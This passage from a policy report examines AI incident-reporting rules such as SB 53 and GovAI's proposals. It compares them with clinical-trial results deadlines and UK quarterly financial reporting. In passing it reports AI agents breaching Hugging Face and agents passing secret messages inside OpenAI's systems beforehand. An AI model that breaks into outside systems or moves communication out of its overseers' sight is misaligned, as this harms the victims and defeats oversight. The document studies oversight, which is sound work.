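In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara notes that the public learned about these cases from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had incident-reporting rules, so GovAI concludes that the rules have important gaps. They do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. Even in the EU, where OpenAI did give notice, the rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons.

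The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent back to the company running it. Hugging Face went days without knowing who had attacked it, and easier tracing might have shortened that time. Developers would also have to plan repairs and share what they learned, and officials would check that they made the repairs.

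Kara also wants governments to try safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbor reduces what a developer loses by telling the truth, much as the severance payment does in Green and Taylor's contract. It is difficult to protect a company that reports a problem without also excusing any recklessness that caused it.

On August 21, OpenAI also called on California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major developer to call for changes to it. The company had already disclosed its worst known case, so it had less to lose from a wider duty than a competitor that had disclosed nothing.

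However, OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The definition might not cover the secret messages that agents passed inside OpenAI's own systems before the attack, although those messages were the sign that could have led to an earlier warning.

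Changing the law would take time. Legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust parts of SB 53 by regulation, according to the Assembly's analysis. Snow promised Cal OES would work with the Legislature if the thresholds needed to change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### What incidents reveal about checkpoints

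Neither GovAI's wider rule nor OpenAI's narrower one would make a bad test score, such as the imaginary Heron's on pathogens, reportable on its own. Developers would probably be more secretive about such a score than they have been about break-ins, because a break-in has a victim who may notice it, call the police and publish an account, while only the developer's staff know Heron's score. The incidents of 2026 may therefore make developers seem more willing to volunteer information about evaluations than they would be.

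Incident duties also give developers a reason not to search their logs, because the reporting period starts only when they discover an incident. A well-designed checkpoint could require them to search by a fixed date and sign a statement of what they found. Anthropic's three cases might then have surfaced without an accident at OpenAI, though the fourth shows that even a careful search can miss something.

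Incidents can still help test whether a checkpoint works. After a break-in, investigators can compare what the developer knew on a given date with what it had told the oversight body by then. In OpenAI's case, they could check the company's records from May against any summary it sent California in June. If the summary left out the irregular activity, they could ask whether the company had hidden it, judged it harmless or never assessed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, and his office could make that comparison if OpenAI filed a summary.

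### Why before and after are hard to compare

Developers disclosed many more incidents in 2026 than in 2025, but models also became much better at acting on their own, so there was more to disclose. Nobody knows how many incidents there were in either year, so the increase does not show that reporting laws made developers more open. For example, if developers had 10 serious incidents in 2025 and disclosed five, then had 100 in 2026 and disclosed 20, disclosures would have quadrupled while the share of incidents disclosed fell from 50% to 20%.

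The best-known disclosures also can't be credited directly to the California law. Snow told lawmakers that the summer's incidents became public through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty. Bauer-Kahan thought this voluntary information was probably more helpful than what SB 53 would have produced. The law might still have encouraged disclosure indirectly, for instance if executives expected an employee to use its whistleblower protections, but press coverage or the fear of a stricter law might have done the same.

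Companies also influenced each other. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and Meta made its own disclosure soon after. A researcher who counted these as three independent decisions would overestimate the evidence.

Private communication also makes the comparison less clear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes voluntary briefings in which a developer might tell a government agency about a new capability or early findings from its own red-teaming. These briefings can be informal, and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. Officials may therefore have received more bad news before 2026 than appears in the public record.

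A new reporting duty could reduce public disclosure while officials learn more. If a developer used to publish three worrying results a year and told officials nothing else, a confidential reporting duty might lead it to send ten results to Cal OES and publish none. The number of public reports would fall from three to zero, while the number of results officials knew about would rise from three to ten.

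Comparing companies instead of years would help only a little. A researcher could compare developers just above and below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but there are few of them, and the largest developers are all on the same side. A more direct test would measure how long an internal result takes to reach an official, and whether that delay shrinks once a duty applies. Companies hold the date of the result and oversight bodies hold the date they received it, so neither can measure the delay alone, and outsiders cannot measure it at all.

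## What reporting deadlines produced in clinical trials and company accounts

Outsiders can measure how long a company takes to publish a drug trial's results, which they can't do for AI evaluations. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, which also shows when each trial finished. Company accounts provide a different test, because Britain began requiring quarterly reports from listed companies in 2007 and stopped in 2014. In both fields, as in AI, people with a stake in the results see them first and must report by a set date.

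### The clock on a clinical trial

A drug that fails a trial may be worth little, so the trial's sponsor, the company or institution in charge of it, has a motive to withhold the results. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, report that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over its suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children.

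In 2007, Congress required sponsors to post trial results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the primary completion date, when the last participant makes the final visit needed to measure the trial's main outcome. Disputes about which trials the law covered lasted until a new rule took effect in 2017, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

The sponsor runs the trial and enters its completion date in the registry, so it has some control over when the reporting deadline falls. But the law makes the sponsor responsible for the accuracy of its entry. If a trial looks overdue only because the sponsor never updated the entry, the sponsor has still broken the law, according to *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). This rule discourages sponsors from neglecting their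 entries, but it doesn't expose a sponsor that enters a completion date later than the true one.

The law exempts phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people. Sponsors can also get a certificate of delay for a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved. In September 2019, 666 trials had a certificate, about one in seven of those otherwise due to report results. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI checkpoint, which is to reveal results before release.

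### Who reported on time

DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials with results due by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36.2%). The median time from a trial's primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

The deadline clearly affected timing, because submissions rose sharply as the due date approached, especially among companies. It is harder to tell whether the deadline made sponsors report results they would otherwise have withheld. A 2015 study found that sponsors had reported only 13.4% of trials within a year, but it counted some trials that the law didn't cover.

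Trials with no legal duty to report results offer another rough comparison. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' trials had no results on the American registry in October 2020. Almost none of those trials were legally required to post results there, and some had probably reported elsewhere. The American requirement therefore probably does increase the number of results posted, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

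Many trial results eventually become public anyway. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had reported results in the registry, in a journal or at a conference for 58% of the trials within two years and 81% within five. A strict deadline would bring forward the results of most trials like these, but for nearly a fifth it would have to make researchers report results they hadn't reported after five years.

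Experienced sponsors were the most likely to report on time. The odds were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, and about three times as high for companies as for universities and other nongovernmental sponsors. If a university had a 30% chance of reporting on time, a similar company would have a chance of about 57%.

US government sponsors did worst, reporting only 31.4% of their trials on time, although government agencies have no share price to protect. Neglect therefore probably explains many missing reports, and an official who took every missing report as a sign of bad news would often be wrong.

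DeVito and colleagues also found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. This would happen if companies report routinely and withhold a few results on purpose, but also if some companies had abandoned the product or gone out of business.

### Whether the bad results came out

Counting submissions cannot show whether the missing results were unfavorable. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in 2026 that companies suppress unfavorable results "far too often", but the agency's announcement gave no breakdown of the missing results.

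Some of the clearest evidence comes from before the 2007 law. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published in a journal and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

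The FDA had seen the results of all 74 trials, including the unfavorable results that companies withheld from doctors, because companies needed its approval to sell the drugs. This supports requiring developers to submit the report to officials before releasing an AI model.

Researchers can also publish a trial on time but change which outcomes they report. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trial reports in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified in advance. In 2019, it reported that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. On average, a report correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and added more than five new outcomes without declaring them.

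Choosing the outcome measure in advance may make bad results harder to hide. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration, which made researchers name their main outcome beforehand, became standard around the same time. Other changes, such as better existing treatments, may explain part of the fall in positive results.

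The developer of Heron, the imaginary AI model from earlier, reported a score of 49% by counting refusals as failures. If the developer had been required to register the test and its scoring rule beforehand, it could not have chosen that rule after seeing the answers.

### Warnings without fines

Sponsors that miss the deadline have faced little risk of a penalty. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) explains that the FDA first sends a private warning and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a notice of noncompliance and waits another 30 days before deciding whether to seek a fine. The maximum fine is $10,000, plus $10,000 for each further day of noncompliance. A sponsor that ignored both warnings for another year could owe about $3.7 million, but one that complied after the first warning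 would pay nothing.

Most late sponsors never get that first warning. According to Columbia Gorge News, the FDA had sent 232 such warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) explains that on March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not cleared a quality check. If the FDA continued to issue about 18 warnings a year, each of those trials would have roughly a 0.6% chance of prompting one in any given year.

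Columbia Gorge News reported that none of the warnings or notices had led to a fine as of April 2026. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. An advocacy group later petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but created a public list of its first-stage warnings, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

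Formal notices may work even without fines. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows a response letter for six of the eight notices, each dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA's latest analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers. That is down from 36% in 2019, but it doesn't prove that sponsors have improved. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not say what period it examined. If its sample included older trials, their sponsors would have had more time to report late.

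A 2026 academic study found similar problems in Europe, where half of all medicine trials were breaking a new transparency law. After 20 health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency promised improvements in July and has begun to deliver them, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026).

The record is better for some duties to run a test. The FDA can require a company to carry out further studies after it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from July 2026, describes research that found companies had completed such requirements and commitments for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. Both can be true if companies usually finish,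 but late. When the FDA names the study, a company has to run it to comply, whereas an AI developer whose duty covers only existing results might comply by not running the test.

### Quarterly reports without the numbers

Companies also have reasons to hold back bad financial news, which can lower the share price and get managers fired. The United States has required quarterly reports since 1970 (Park 2020, *Do the Securities Laws Promote Short-Termism?*). Britain's 2007 rule was much looser. Between their half-yearly and annual reports, companies had to explain important events and describe their financial position in general terms, but did not have to report sales or earnings.

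*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) compared companies that had already published quarterly reports voluntarily with companies that the rule forced to start. The table shows how disclosure changed.

| Type of disclosure | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports with both sales and earnings, all companies | 16% | 8% |
| Quarterly reports with both sales and earnings, companies that had reported voluntarily | 52% | 19% |
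| Quarterly reports without both figures, all companies | 14% | 92% |
| Forecasts of annual sales or earnings, all companies | 28% | 50% |

By 2010, every company in the sample was filing quarterly reports, but the share giving both sales and earnings had halved. Among reports from 100 companies, 36% contained only descriptions, such as a statement that the annual forecast still held. Another 47% gave some figures but neither sales nor earnings. The reports ranged from one page to 40.

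Nallareddy and colleagues think that companies already publishing detailed figures may have cut back because they realized the regulator would accept less. The financial crisis began at about the same time and may also have made companies more cautious. This part of the study has no comparison group, because the companies that the rule forced to report had no earlier quarterly reports. Even so, the loss of detail is a warning for AI, because developers that used to disclose more may decide that a vague summary is enough if an oversight body accepts one.

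Earlier research found unusual price movements and trading on the days companies issued the new statements, so the statements gave investors some new information. More companies also published forecasts. Analysts' forecast errors fell for the companies forced to report, relative to those that had reported voluntarily, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. The number of analysts following a company rose in both groups, so the study does not show that the rule caused the increase.

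Britain dropped the requirement in November 2014. National Grid, a large power network operator, stopped its quarterly statements two months later, according to IR Magazine's *National Grid drops quarterly reporting to stress long term* (2015). But by October 2016, only 9% of companies in the sample had stopped, and those were more likely to lose analysts. The rest kept reporting voluntarily, probably in part because investors expected it. Confidential AI summaries have no such audience, so developers would have less reason to keep sending them if the duty ended.

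### Whether managers changed their behavior

Britain dropped its quarterly reporting rule because officials feared that frequent reports made managers neglect the long term. Nallareddy and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies that had to start quarterly reporting did not change their investment relative to companies that were already doing it.

Older American evidence differs. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied companies that regulators forced to report more often. Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia* reports that these companies cut their annual capital investment by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets. The results may differ because the British statements rarely contained earnings figures, so managers had less reason to cut investment to improve their reported earnings. Precise AI reports could likewise have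 stronger side effects than vague ones, such as developers training a model to do well on the reported test.

Another American study found that earnings news came out sooner at companies that chose to report more often, but not at companies that were forced to. Comparing voluntary reporters with other companies could therefore exaggerate the effect of a legal duty.

A standard database can also mislead researchers. A study of European companies concluded that compulsory quarterly reports led managers to distort their operations to improve earnings. Nallareddy and colleagues objected that the study's database sometimes filled in missing quarterly figures by dividing half-yearly ones. They collected the British data by hand and found no such effect.

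### The American debate over half-yearly reports

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. This was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of Wharton professors' argument that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

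Professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts warn that semiannual reporting would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Investors in one survey mostly favored keeping quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). The campaign website Keep It Quarterly reports that 99% of more than 200,000 public comments opposed the change (2026, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*). Such campaigns urge people to comment, so that figure is a poor guide to wider opinion.

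Persson (2026) worries in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that giving companies more options could make reporting less standardized. California's AI law gives developers a similar choice of schedule, but investors could at least see which companies had switched to half-yearly reports and ask why.

### Why some duties worked better

The table compares both older duties with California's internal-use summaries, the closest thing to an AI checkpoint in current law.

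| Feature | US trial results | UK quarterly statements, 2007–2014 | California's AI risk summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the result first | The sponsor | The company's managers | The developer |
| What sets the date | The last visit needed to measure the main outcome, plus one year | The company's financial year | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule |
| Required content | Results in standard tables | A general description, with no required figures | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
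| Who can notice a missing report | Anyone | Anyone | Cal OES |
| Outside check | Registry staff review the quality of entries | Auditors check the annual accounts | None required by the state law |
| Outcome | 64% submitted by September 2019, 41% on time | All companies in the 2010 sample filed, but only 8% gave both sales and earnings | Not public |

Trial sponsors and AI developers both hold results that could damage a valuable product. But a sponsor usually registers a trial before the results exist, so outsiders know to expect them. A sponsor also has a year to report, which would be far too long for AI models that change every few months.

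Financial reports come at about the right frequency for AI, but companies and investors already agree on what sales and earnings mean. If a company hides a problem in a quarterly statement, the audited annual accounts may expose it within months. California has no similar later audit that might expose a dangerous AI test score.

The two older duties fell short in different ways. Nearly all companies in Britain filed because they had to report little, while the United States required specific results from trial sponsors and did not receive many of them. California's rule looks more like Britain's, since a developer could satisfy it every quarter with a short, general summary.

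AI has no single measure as stable as earnings, but an oversight body could standardize parts of the report. It could require each developer to list which dangers it tested for, how many questions it used, how it treated refusals and how long experts spent trying to get dangerous answers. Developers would register these choices before testing and explain any later changes. The list would need regular updates because older tests may be too easy for newer models.

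The trial record also suggests that a fine does little if sponsors don't expect to pay it. The $10,000 daily fine is large enough to matter to many sponsors, yet a third of the results were missing in 2019. The antidepressant makers faced no such fine, but they gave the FDA their bad results because they could not sell the drugs without its approval. A short but certain delay to a model's release could therefore do more to make developers disclose bad results than a large fine that officials never impose.

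Because inexperienced trial sponsors were much worse at reporting, reminders and a simple form may be enough to get some of them to report on time, without punishment. The largest AI developers have staff, lawyers and regular testing programs, so officials would have less reason to blame a missing report on inexperience.

Public records can partly make up for weak enforcement. The FDA does not publicly track whether sponsors comply, so researchers at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute do. Their website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, names the sponsor of each overdue trial and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. California could allow similar tracking by publishing when each developer's summary was due and when it arrived, without revealing any test results.
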